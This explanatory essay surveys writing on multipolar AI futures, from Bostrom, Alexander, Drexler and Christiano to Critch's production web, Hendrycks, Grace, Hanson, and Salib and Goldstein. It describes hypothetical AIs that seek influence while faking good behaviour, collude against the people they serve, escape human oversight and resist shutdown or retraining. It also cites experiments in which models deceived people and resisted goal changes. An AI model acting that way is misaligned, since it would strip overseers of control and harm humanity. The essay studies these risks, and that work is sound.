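# Would a world of many AI systems with different goals be bad for humans?

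## How the question arose: from one dominant AI to many

In a world with many powerful AI systems, several companies and states would each run large numbers of them. A bank's systems would negotiate loans with a manufacturer's, one country's military AI would monitor another's, and millions of people would have assistants that shop, bargain and file complaints for them. The systems would trade and compete on behalf of people who want different things. Researchers call this a multipolar outcome, in which several AI systems, or several groups using them, hold comparable power and none dominates. In a unipolar outcome, or singleton, one AI system or group makes the most important decisions and nobody can effectively challenge it.

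These definitions count centres of power, and the number of programs running is a poor guide to that count. A million copies of one model may amount to a single power if they share a goal, much as an army's soldiers do, while copies that work faithfully for rival owners may amount to several.

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that differ from those its users or makers intended. AIs can have conflicting goals without being misaligned, since systems that perfectly serve two rival firms will still work against each other.

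Whether a world of many AIs would be bad for humans depends on three things. The first is whether there would still be many over time, since one AI could defeat or absorb the rest. The second is whether, if many remain, humans would keep power and income among systems that do most work better than they can. The third is whether the AIs would fight one another, harming humans in the process, or combine against the people they serve. For years few writers took up these questions, because most expected one AI to dominate. As late as January 2026, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) described the many-AI world as "still fairly underexplored".

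### Why early writers expected a single winner

The expectation that one AI would dominate rested mainly on recursive self-improvement, which Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) lists first among the assumptions behind that view. An AI that is good at AI research improves its own design, the improved version is better at research, and the cycle repeats.

How much this helps a front-runner depends on the speed of the cycle compared with the size of the lead. Suppose an AI's ability doubles every *d* months, and a rival follows the same path *T* months behind. The leader is then always 2^(*T*/*d*) times as capable as the rival. With a six-month lead, the leader is 64 times as capable if ability doubles every month. If ability doubles every year, the leader is only about 1.4 times as capable, and the rival can still compete.

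According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential early writer on the danger from AI, assumed that AI capabilities would double in seconds to hours, so almost any lead would have been enough for one AI to dominate. The same essay says that, as of January 2026, developers commonly needed three to six months to train a new model. At that pace, a company a few months ahead would complete one or two rounds of training before its competitors began. Because training takes this long, the essay leans weakly against a very fast cycle, but it allows that an AI might find ways to improve without retraining.

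A lead in ability must still become a victory. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft titled *The Polarity Problem*, reduced this step to an inequality. They imagine two AIs. The first attacks as soon as it can, the second builds a defence as soon as it can, and an attack permanently disempowers any rival that has no defence in place. One AI ends up alone exactly when

attack time < lag time + defence time.

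If the second AI starts 60 days after the first, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, the first AI wins easily, because the defence wouldn't be ready until day 63. If the lag is only 15 days and an attack takes 30, a 3-day defence is ready on day 18 and both survive. The inequality favours the attacker, because a defender that works as fast still loses if it started later. For someone who expects lags of months and attacks that take days, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate a probability of at least 0.92 that a single AI wins.

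Much of that figure comes from the model's assumptions that the AIs cannot bargain and that an attack on an undefended rival always succeeds. A real front-runner might prefer to wait or trade if it doubted its attack would work or feared damage to itself, and each day of waiting would give the rival more time to finish its defence.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also argue that humans should hope for the multipolar result. If each new AI has a one in ten chance of sharing human values, then a single winner has only a one in ten chance of sharing them. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs would take humanity's side, and humans could gain influence through coalitions, as small states do. The two philosophers hold this view tentatively, and only if lasting wars among the AIs are rare. Their argument also depends on the friendly AIs keeping both their power and their values while competing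 with the rest, which Nick Bostrom had already given reasons to doubt.

### Bostrom on competition and copying

The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted most of *Superintelligence* (2014) to the danger from a single AI, but one chapter deals with multipolar outcomes. It starts from a scenario associated with the economist Robin Hanson, in which regulation is light, property rights are strong, and digital minds are cheap to run. Some of these minds might be emulations, which are software copies of human brains.

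Bostrom's argument rests on the fact that software can copy itself. A human population needs decades to double, while a population of digital minds could double in minutes and soon fill all the available hardware. He imagines clans that start with some property and choose different policies. One spends its wealth and becomes poor. Another copies its members until each has barely enough to keep running. A third lets its numbers grow more slowly than its capital, so its members get richer. Redistributing wealth to all the new copies would push everybody towards bare subsistence, but without redistribution the thrifty, who could include humans, can keep what they have. Bostrom grants that humans' total wealth might grow even if the AIs were misaligned, although their share of the economy would shrink towards nothing. All of this depends on the machines continuing to respect human property.

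Competition would also shape the minds themselves. An owner who can copy workers will copy the ones that work hardest for the least. Minds might rent out pieces of their own thinking, buying arithmetic from one supplier and eloquence from another, and those that kept doing everything themselves would grow steadily poorer than their rivals. Bostrom suggests that play helps young animals to learn, and that much art and humour may have evolved as an extravagant display of fitness. Machines can copy skills directly and hire auditors to certify their qualities, so they might not need play, art or humour. At the extreme, the most competitive systems might not be conscious, leaving a technically advanced economy with nobody to enjoy it. Bostrom argues that no one has given a good reason to think competition would stop short of this, though he does not predict it.

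The argument depends on how strong selection is. Selection requires easy copying, differences that pass from one copy to the next, and no authority able to limit reproduction. An authority strong enough to impose such limits on everyone would be a singleton, and Bostrom thought one could still form long after a multipolar start. For example, two projects a few days apart might both get through the first leap to superintelligence. If the next breakthrough then took only hours, a lead of a few days would be decisive, unless spying spread the new technology just as fast.

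Organisations might also grow until one of them ruled. Firms and states today lose much of their effort to office politics and supervision. Bostrom borrowed the researcher Carl Shulman's idea of a "superorganism", a group of copies so devoted to a common goal that any member would accept deletion to serve it. Such a group would avoid those losses, and a government could staff its army and police with copies of one carefully vetted, loyal mind. Finally, rivals might unite by treaty to avoid war. Bostrom was less sure of this route because each side would have to check that the other was not cheating, which would be hard when digital minds can design a weapon and leave little physical trace.

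### The race to the bottom

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) stated the worry about competition in its most general form. He had been reading Bostrom's book and Allen Ginsberg's poem about Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. He used the god's name for systems that everyone inside hates but no one has the power to leave.

The mechanism is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor gives up something they all value because any that keeps it falls behind. For example, two AI companies might each have to decide whether to test a new model fully or cut the testing short. The invented numbers below represent how good each outcome is for each company, counting both its profits and its own wish to avoid an accident. Company A's number comes first.

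| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts testing | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests fully, A does better by cutting back on testing (4 against 3), because it reaches the market first. If B cuts back, A still does better by cutting back (2 against 1), because otherwise it loses its customers. B faces the same choice, so both cut back and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both tested fully. The pressure gets worse with many companies and repeated rounds, because companies that test on principle shrink, leaving those willing to cut back. None of this requires a misaligned AI, since the payoffs would be the same if A's managers were replaced with software that does exactly what A's owners want.

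Alexander lists several restraints on such races, including spare resources, physical limits and coordination. A company with a surplus can afford to test. An employer cannot make people work without sleep, however fierce the competition. A law can change the payoffs. For example, a 2-point fine for cutting lowers A's payoff from 4 to 2 or from 2 to 0, so testing becomes the better choice whatever B does. Alexander expected technology to weaken all of these restraints, partly because digital workers need no sleep.

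One reply is that people are less selfish than this argument assumes. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander assumes wholly selfish behaviour, and suggests that 95% selfishness would be enough to change the outlook. It would not be enough in the table above, where testing becomes the better choice only if a company values its rival's payoff more than half as much as its own. A little goodwill makes more difference when there is less to gain from cheating, or when the same parties meet again and can punish a cheat. The reply is therefore strongest for settled industries and weakest for a race to win a one-time prize.

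In 2016 Alexander applied the idea to a fully automated economy in *Ascended Economy?*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers want wages, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software, because each change raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares, and the customers become trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. Output keeps growing even though no person receives any of it.

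Alexander thought this should not happen by default, because the first companies have to sell to humans, later ones sell to companies that sell to humans, and the original investment is human money. A closed loop, such as a steelmaker that wants only mining robots and a robot maker that wants only steel, would have to form by accident. He did think that small errors could add up. If a hundred layers of firms lie between a mine and a consumer, and each serves the next slightly wrongly, the mine may end up serving nobody. He worried more about control, because governments already struggle to restrain companies run by people, and an automated company would have no scruples except those its programmers had managed to write into it. It would treat each law as an obstacle to profit. Alexander doubted the whole scenario, because he expected a superintelligence to emerge from a laboratory before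 such an economy could develop. The AI researcher Andrew Critch later worked out a more detailed version called the production web.

### Services instead of agents

Bostrom and Alexander wrote mainly about systems that pursue open-ended goals. The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that advanced AI need not pursue such goals. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, general intelligence belongs to a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task and stops. A translation service might draw on superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry, but it only translates text. It has no long-term plans, so it has no reason to protect itself or gather resources.

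In Drexler's account, AI services include the development of new services, which allows the rapid self-improvement of the older picture without an AI that rewrites itself. Research tools speed up the making of better research tools, while people direct the work and developers test each product before releasing it. Drexler argued that a company that can order a service for any task gains almost nothing by also building an unstable general agent. He also warned that criminals could buy services, that some services would be addictive, and that the same tools would make dangerous agents easier to build.

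The main objection is that many users will want agents. A customer offered a list of excellent services still has to decide what to order, check the results and fit them together. Someone who wants to be richer by the end of the year would rather hand over the whole job, with a budget and little supervision. An AI that can do that job must plan over long periods and acquire resources. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made this point three years before Drexler's report in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Later developments fit the objection better than Drexler's model. Developers came to train one large general system and adapt it to many jobs, whereas Drexler's report had suggested to many readers a separate system for each job. Developers now sell these general systems as agents.

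Drexler argued that competition gives leaders little incentive to hand the most important strategic decisions over to AI, because they can take a machine's advice and still make the choice themselves. This is plausible for choices that a board or a cabinet makes once a month, but much less so for the thousands of smaller decisions in trading, purchasing or computer security, where a firm that waits for human approval loses to one that does not.

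## How competition among AIs could push humans aside, 2019 to 2023

If firms that wait for human approval lose to firms that don't, people may hand over one decision after another without choosing to give up control. Between 2019 and 2023, several researchers described in detail how humans could lose their power, or their lives, through such competition in a world with no dominant AI.

### Christiano: measurable goals and hidden ambitions

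In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ways AI could go badly for humans. Both assume that AI has spread widely through the economy and that nobody has learned how to make it reliably do what people want. He thought a different scenario, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, was unlikely.

The first concerns goals that are easy to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it favours goals that are easy to measure. But police can reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints instead of preventing crimes, and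 a fund can increase its clients' wealth on paper without giving them more control over anything real.

Christiano expects measurable targets to diverge from what people want as AI gets better at pursuing them. Companies would profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors would still own their shares, but their advisers would trick them into thinking their money was changing the world. For a while people would notice these problems and fix the targets. Eventually the fixes would become too complicated for humans to design, and the AIs that designed them would be pursuing some other measurable target. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because for a time they really would be getting richer.

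Human institutions already have this weakness, and Christiano admits that the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. His argument is most convincing where people learn about results only through the systems that produce them. An investor, for example, may have no independent way to check what a fund's money achieved, whereas a family knows when its house has been burgled, regardless of the crime statistics.

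The second failure comes from influence-seeking, meaning behaviour that gains power or resources because these help with almost any goal. Training tries out many versions of a system and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own purposes would also score well, because doing so would get it released and trusted. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. One reason to worry is that many goals lead to influence-seeking, while few match what the developer intended. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it was capable enough to fake them. He found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default.

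At first these systems would behave well, because being useful earns money and trust. Occasionally one would fail badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, and people would deal with it. But as society came to depend on automation, it would eventually be unable to recover if many systems failed at once. From then on, an influence-seeking system would have more to gain from a breakdown than from continued good behaviour. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might make a few systems fail. Those failures would expose other systems to conditions unlike any in their training, and the failures would spread. Afterwards people would be left with many powerful systems that they could not get rid of.

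The AIs could all stop cooperating without planning it together, because the same change in circumstances would give each of them the same reason to stop. Having many AIs would therefore protect people only if the systems were different enough to fail at different times, or if people could still run essential services without them. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which generals one day find that their automated army ignores an order.

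### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, a former algorithmic stock trader and research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shifted attention from the goals of individual AIs to the competition between them. A RAAP is a social process that continues no matter which person, firm or machine carries out each step.

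Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Different people may lead at different times, so it is also agent-agnostic. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to separate that friend from the group. Similarly, Critch thought that correcting or shutting down one AI or one company might be harder and less effective than changing the conditions under which all of them compete.

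His main story, the production web, develops Scott Alexander's idea of an economy that runs without people:

1. Competing technology firms sell software that studies a company's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them.
2. Companies that don't use the software fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes including chief executives.
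3. The most automated companies make deals fastest and trade more and more with one another. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities link up with robotic manufacturers to form a web that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. One company develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years software and robots replace almost all the workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
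5. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that the courts, which judge monopolies by their effect on consumers, can find no harm.
6. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time humans agree that the companies' goals threaten them, they depend on well-defended factories for their basic needs.
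7. The companies no longer need to please anyone. Production slowly uses up or ruins farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

In a second version, software replaces the engineers first and the managers later. In a third, banks automate to avoid losing customers, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the automated companies and boom, while stricter countries must relax their rules or fall behind. All three versions end the same way because competition keeps removing the slowest human step. Critch therefore wanted researchers to work on reducing competitive pressure as well as on giving each AI better goals. He added that some RAAPs are good, and he supported a proposal to have regulators compete to find the best ways of controlling AI.

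Critch also described a flash war, in which two countries each build an AI to watch the other's weapons and set it to answer any attack with total destruction. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. Having people check the alarms changes little if they are ordered to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack.

Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, compared how stories like these relate and what each assumes. Slow stories assume more about human behaviour than fast ones do. An AI that takes over in days gives nobody time to respond, but the production web grows for years, so the story only works if owners and governments keep letting it grow. One reviewer of Critch's post objected that it assumes a large part of the economy will always make the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time,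 and customers may rebel. This would slow the web's growth and give governments more time to act, but it would not remove the pressure to automate.

### Would obedient AIs prevent it?

Commenters on Critch's post argued at length about whether these disasters could happen if each AI had one-to-one alignment, meaning that it reliably tried to do what its own user or owner wanted, whatever this did to others. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, thought the stories described ordinary misalignment, because the management software plainly fails the companies that use it. She agreed that AIs faithful to different owners might still harm one another, as fishing crews do when each takes too many fish. But she suggested that such AIs could work out for themselves how to cooperate, since each would gain from it.

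Christiano agreed with Kosoy. He argued that a faithful company would also automate, trade at high speed and reinvest most of its profits, but would eventually use its wealth as its shareholders wished. He asked Critch to name a decision where a faithful automated chief executive would stop benefiting the shareholders. He also asked why the software wouldn't tell the board and propose a deal with competitors if the company was heading for disaster.

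Critch replied that the board would have told it not to. At first the software would meet the directors regularly to check that it was doing what they wanted. But the meetings would slow the company down, so the directors would hold fewer, even if the software warned that its decisions would then match their wishes less well. The boards would be in a race to the bottom, and antitrust law might stop them from agreeing to keep the meetings.

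Critch also objected to treating alignment as something an AI either has or lacks. An AI might be 99.99% aligned, and small shortfalls can add up, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. This calculation assumes that each decision builds on the errors of the last and that nobody corrects them. After 1,000 steps the figure is still about 0.90, so reviews that caught and reversed the errors every 1,000 steps would keep it from falling further. His two replies therefore depend on each other, because the errors build up only if boards give up the reviews.

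Christiano disagreed that such software was nearly aligned. He considered an AI that keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants to be a central example of misalignment. Another commenter suggested that the two men might disagree mainly about how much work the reviews would take. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, an AI that went wrong without them would be only slightly misaligned, but if each review took a large part of the effort of the original training, Christiano's description would fit better.

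One commenter offered a case that suits Critch's argument better than the production web does. Suppose two AIs each give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources. If each chooses its best response to the other, they might still end up in a ruthless contest that makes the Earth uninhabitable. But the commenter thought that an AI that chose its strategies by predicting what humans would approve of would avoid such a contest, and that AIs that bargained so badly would probably also be bad at gaining resources.

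Carl Shulman argued that governments could intervene. The United States, its main allies and China produced about two-fifths of the world's output, and these governments were willing to regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that everyone, including them, was about to die, and there would be few enough leaders to reach a deal. Shulman thought that reasonably good one-to-one alignment would remove most of the risk. The exception was a world where AI lets tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers can stop them. He also thought the United States and China probably would not knowingly take enormous risks if they had faithful advisers, but he accepted that they might.

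Critch was less confident in governments. He estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to give up control over their technology until humans died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. Both figures were well below his estimates from three years earlier, partly because computer scientists had begun to discuss such dangers more openly. These are personal judgements, but they show how far he had moved from the older assumption that a single AI was the main danger.

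Another commenter argued that a flash war could happen even with faithful AIs. The systems might be bad at military strategy and sincerely persuade their leaders to make threats that later trigger a war. Shulman replied that an AI trusted with nuclear weapons should be able to forecast that danger. The commenter answered that leaders might trust such an AI because it was excellent at other tasks. This objection applies even if one-to-one alignment succeeds, because a faithful AI can still have poor judgement.

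Rohin Shah summarised the debate in his *Alignment Newsletter* and concluded that the production web story requires both misaligned AIs and poor coordination among humans. He thought fixing either problem would make the story much less likely, and Critch agreed.

### What it costs to keep human values

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how much of an advantage an AI gains by ignoring human needs. Critch feared that organisations that care only about getting more resources would outgrow those that spend some of their wealth on human happiness. Christiano replied that the resource-seekers would win "very, very slowly". If everyone else saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, spending the rest on living well, he wrote, your share of the economy will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

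The exact figure depends on how saving turns into growth. Suppose your wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income you save, everyone earns the same return, and you own only a small part of the economy. While the others' wealth grows 10,000-fold, yours grows by

10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900.

Your share then falls to about 69% of what it was, a smaller loss than Christiano's. His figure fits a different model, in which growth comes in rounds and each owner spends part of their total wealth before reinvesting the rest. Each round multiplies your share by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so it halves after about 17 rounds. The economy would have to grow by about 72% a round to grow 10,000-fold in that time.

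In both models, you end up thousands of times richer while spending five times as large a share of your income as your rivals spend of theirs. If human needs cost only a few per cent of income, competition alone would take a very long time to push humans out.

The result is much worse for people who spend most of what they earn. Christiano mentioned that the world saved only about 25% of its income. Under the first model, people who kept saving 25% while machines saved everything would be ten times richer after the same growth, but their share of total wealth would fall to a thousandth of its starting value. People who own nothing and live on wages would have no savings to grow.

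The example also assumes that property is secure and that food, land and clean air do not become far more expensive relative to incomes. Christiano noted that taxes usually cost savers much more than this small difference in saving rates does, and that war can take wealth even faster. Most importantly, the example assumes that the AI managing your money is working for you, which is why he thought one-to-one alignment mattered more than the pressure to save.

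Critch accepted that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years. He imagined two countries whose cultures both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that cares only about efficiency builds fully automated companies, and that country pulls ahead. The other country copies those companies to keep up. The efficiency-focused groups in both countries then cooperate easily, because they want the same simple thing, and together they overwhelm the cultures that produced them.

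Christiano could not see why automated companies would cooperate. An American manufacturer that gave its best methods to Chinese competitors would lose money and fall behind them. Critch answered that automated companies might be better at finding deals that benefit both sides. Two monopolies, for example, might agree to charge each other lower prices. The two did not reach agreement on this point.

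### Natural selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution could favour harmful AIs even without such cooperation. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI systems meet all three because companies build many different models, developers reuse the data and designs of successful ones, and customers adopt some models far more widely than others.

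A small advantage is enough for less careful AI systems to outnumber more careful ones. Suppose one version of a purchasing agent asks its owner before doing anything unusual, and another acts without asking. They start out equally common, but the second saves time, so its numbers grow 10% faster each quarter. After five years it makes up about 87% of the agents in use, even if no customer wanted a less careful one.

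Hendrycks expected competition among AIs to spread selfish traits. He used "selfish" as biologists do, for behaviour that helps a design spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI has selfish feelings. An AI that deceives people when that is useful, gathers power and makes itself hard to replace may last longer than one that always gives way to humans. The forces that make animals help each other would do little to make AIs help people. Animals help their relatives, but AIs would be more closely related to other AIs than to humans. Animals also help those who can return the favour, but humans would have less and less to offer AIs.

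One objection is that developers choose which systems to copy. Dog breeders turned wolves into animals that obey people, and AI companies have even more control, since they can inspect a model, retrain it or delete it. Customers don't want an assistant that steals from them, so selection should make assistants more honest with their owners.

This reply holds for faults that the owner can see and dislikes. It is weaker for the hidden influence-seeking that Christiano described, because developers cannot select against what they don't detect. It is also weak for behaviour that helps the owner but hurts someone else. A company may be happy to buy more copies of an AI that misleads competitors or hides the company's pollution. The pressure against such systems would have to come from their victims, or from courts and regulators acting for them.

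## Whether law, trade and rivalry would protect humans, 2022 to 2026

Christiano, Critch and Hendrycks all expected more capable AIs to end up with more power than people. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts questioned how reliably greater capability leads to greater power. She divided the usual argument for catastrophe into three steps: superhuman AIs will probably pursue goals, most of those goals will be very bad for humans, and if most such AIs have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. She found gaps in every step. The third step matters most for a world of many AIs, because it assumes that AIs with bad goals will be able to achieve them.

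### Grace's doubts about AI power

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what other people discovered and built, and from the job, money and rights that let him use it. Similarly, an AI somewhat smarter than a person wouldn't suddenly have better technology than everyone else. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann worked on it.

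Such an AI would usually gain most by selling its work, as people do. But if the law gives AIs no right to wages or property, their owners get the money, and the AIs can't use earnings to gain power gradually. Employers also have reason to avoid workers whose motives they can't check. However, Grace thought AIs would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, so these barriers might only slow them down.

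She also doubted that most goals give an AI good reason to seize the world. Grace used her own wish for a good romance as an example. Ruling the universe might help her find one, but conquest is so difficult and expensive that she has no reason to consider it. An AI would find conquest easier than she would, but nobody has shown that it would be easy enough to be the AI's best plan. In one of her scenarios, AIs try to increase Amazon's market share by mostly legal means. People end up buying far too much, but the AIs don't kill everyone, because that is never the best way to increase sales.

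Her final objection is that the same three steps apply to corporations, which pursue profit, can do far more than any individual, and seek power. Corporations cause real harm, but few people expect them to end humanity. If that is because they consist of people or coordinate badly, anyone making the argument about AI must show that AIs lack these limits. Grace concluded that the risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone could consider catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

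Later in 2022 the alignment researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied that corporations do have those limits. Each employs a small part of humanity, and its employees only partly share its aims. They also thought Grace had focused too much on AIs slightly more capable than a person, when developers would keep building stronger ones. For example, a political party might win an election by using an AI that places advertisements well. Once the other party has one too, each needs a better AI than its opponent's. Jenner and Treutlein expected this to continue until AIs could overpower humanity.

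A commenter objected that humanity's defences would improve as well, partly because some AIs could keep others in check. Modern weapons have made each soldier far deadlier, but no soldier can take over a country alone, and many coups fail because the plotters can't trust one another. One of the two researchers admitted that their reply had not dealt well with this point. He still expected that AIs meant to compete with or check one another would at some stage collude against the people they serve.

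Events have since tested some of Grace's premises. In one of her hopeful scenarios, most customers want systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture, and agents are rare. Developers now sell agents that often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In the same scenario, training never produces an agent unexpectedly. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, cites experiments in which AI models deceived people and resisted attempts to change their goals. Grace's premise about rights still holds, because AIs remain the property of the companies that make them. No experiment has shown how much a group of powerful AIs would have to give up to seize control.

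### Hanson's case for law

Grace's barriers might not last, so it matters what else could restrain AIs far more capable than people. The economist Robin Hanson's answer is law. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he described asking his students what kind of robots they would want in future. Most wanted weak, stupid ones that were easy to kill. Hanson compared the question to choosing a country to live in. You would want one where you could sell your skills, buy good things cheaply and not fear robbery or murder. You wouldn't look for sickly, stupid people or study surveys of their values.

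Hanson argued that while robots are about as capable as people, people should want law-abiding robots that make productive partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, people should choose as retirees would. They would have few skills to sell but could live off their property, provided the robots applied the same law to humans as to each other. Hanson thought this would give humans a "comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

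Grace at first doubted that law could restrain AIs much stronger than people, but changed her mind somewhat in an early post, *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever the strong attack the weak. AIs that wanted to rob humans would have to persuade the holders of most of the world's power to drop that commitment at the same time. They would face two obstacles, even if they weren't kind. Anyone they approached might report them, and a bigger plot is easier to discover. A successful plot would also show that a majority can rob a minority, and some of the plotters might be in the next minority.

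Both obstacles are weaker if only a few AIs hold most of the power, because a few conspirators can agree more easily than millions. They are also weaker if there is an obvious line between humans and AIs, because each AI can then guess that the others will join in, and has little reason to fear that the robbery will spread to AIs. Grace therefore wanted one legal system for everyone, and many kinds of robots and human-robot combinations to blur the line.

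Hanson applied his view to modern AI in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He expected many organisations to supply many competing AIs under ordinary law. Makers and customers would roughly choose how the AIs behave, test them in unusual situations and bear the losses from most mistakes. The worst failures would resemble military coups or managers stealing from owners, and liability law could cover harm to outsiders. He pointed out that working adults could already kill all retired people and take their savings. In his view, kindness does less to prevent this than fear of punishment, or fear that a second revolution would target the people who started the first.

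He made a similar argument about large organisations, which are already far more capable than any individual. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's 2023 response, quotes him as saying that competition between organisations "keeps them tolerable". This is convincing when customers can leave a bad company and courts can punish it, but less so when all the competitors harm the same outsiders. In Critch's production web, people still own shares in the companies, but competition drives those companies to ruin the air and water.

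Hanson put the chance of a sudden takeover by one self-improving AI at much less than 1%, because the AI would have to find a much faster way to improve itself, and the method would have to work for almost every task. The AI would also have to become an agent and change its goals radically, all without its owners noticing. If each of these five conditions had an independent 30% chance, for example, the chance of all five would be about 0.2%. Critics replied that an AI might have bad goals from the start, so they wouldn't need to change, and that companies are already building agents on purpose. Without those two conditions, the same calculation gives about 3%. The result depends heavily on which conditions are needed and whether they are independent.

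Hanson also expected people to have plenty of time to prepare. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that the economy would go through a transition lasting about a decade, "sometime in the next few centuries". AI developers expect far less time. According to Salib and Goldstein, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicts that AI will outperform humans at most valuable work before 2029, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gives it an even chance of doing so by 2030.

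Hanson's idea of a good outcome also differs from that of many people who worry about AI. He accepts that AIs may gradually come to own most of the world's wealth and run civilisation. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues for freeing "our artificial descendants" to choose what they become, and in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he denies that future AIs are rivals living alongside humans. Someone could accept all his predictions and still think that humans would lose something important.

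### What human work would be worth

Hanson's retired humans live on their property because he does not expect their work to be worth much. Economics offers a more hopeful possibility, comparative advantage, in which two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Suppose an AI with a robot body can write 100 reports or clean 10 rooms in an hour, while a person can write 1 report or clean 1 room. The AI gives up 10 reports for each room it cleans, while the person gives up only 1. If the AI gives the person 5 reports to clean a room, it ends up 5 reports ahead, and the person gets 5 reports for an hour's work instead of 1.

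This works because the AI has a limited number of hours. If anyone can run another copy for $1 an hour, including the robot, then 10 clean rooms cost $1, and nobody will pay a person more than 10 cents for a room. If the AI does a task 100 times faster than a person, one hour of its work replaces 100 hours of human work. Those 100 hours are worth at most $1, so a person can earn at most about one cent an hour. In general,

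highest human wage = hourly cost of an AI copy ÷ how many times faster it works.

Comparative advantage still holds, since the person may have nothing better to do than work for a cent an hour. But working 2,000 hours a year would earn them only $20. Even at a task where the AI was no faster, the wage could not rise above $1 an hour. The exceptions would be jobs that AIs can't do and jobs where customers want a human, such as priest or football player.

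Salib and Goldstein are more optimistic about human labour. They argue that humans may keep a comparative advantage even after AIs surpass them at every valuable task, because AI labour may become extremely valuable. For example, if a chip shortage raised the cost of an AI copy to $1,000 an hour, a person working 100 times more slowly could earn up to $10 an hour. But the cost of living might also rise if the owners of AIs outbid people for land and electricity. Hanson instead expects AIs to be plentiful because they are easy to copy. He thinks competition will keep their wages close to the cost of running them, which would also keep human wages low.

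Owning capital then matters much more than working. Someone with $1,000 invested at 2% would receive $20 a year, as much as the worker in the example earns. Hanson's Quillette essay divides the world into three groups: AIs; people who own AIs or the things AIs need, such as energy and patents; and everybody else. Almost everyone today belongs to the third group. If AI took most jobs suddenly, Hanson writes, most people in this group might starve without enough charity.

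Some people want governments to tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income. Hanson objects that the AI economy might be concentrated in a few countries, leaving other governments with little to tax. He prefers insurance that would pay out only if AI suddenly took most jobs, backed by a worldwide portfolio of the assets that AIs need. This could protect people in poor countries, but only if someone bought the policies before the jobs disappeared and courts still enforced human claims. Governments that no longer need workers may care less about protecting them, a worry known as the "intelligence curse".

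### Giving AIs rights

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law gives humans and AIs reasons to attack each other. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it will want to switch the AI off or retrain it. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist. Its resistance makes people try harder to shut it down, and both sides come to see an early, decisive attack as the safest choice.

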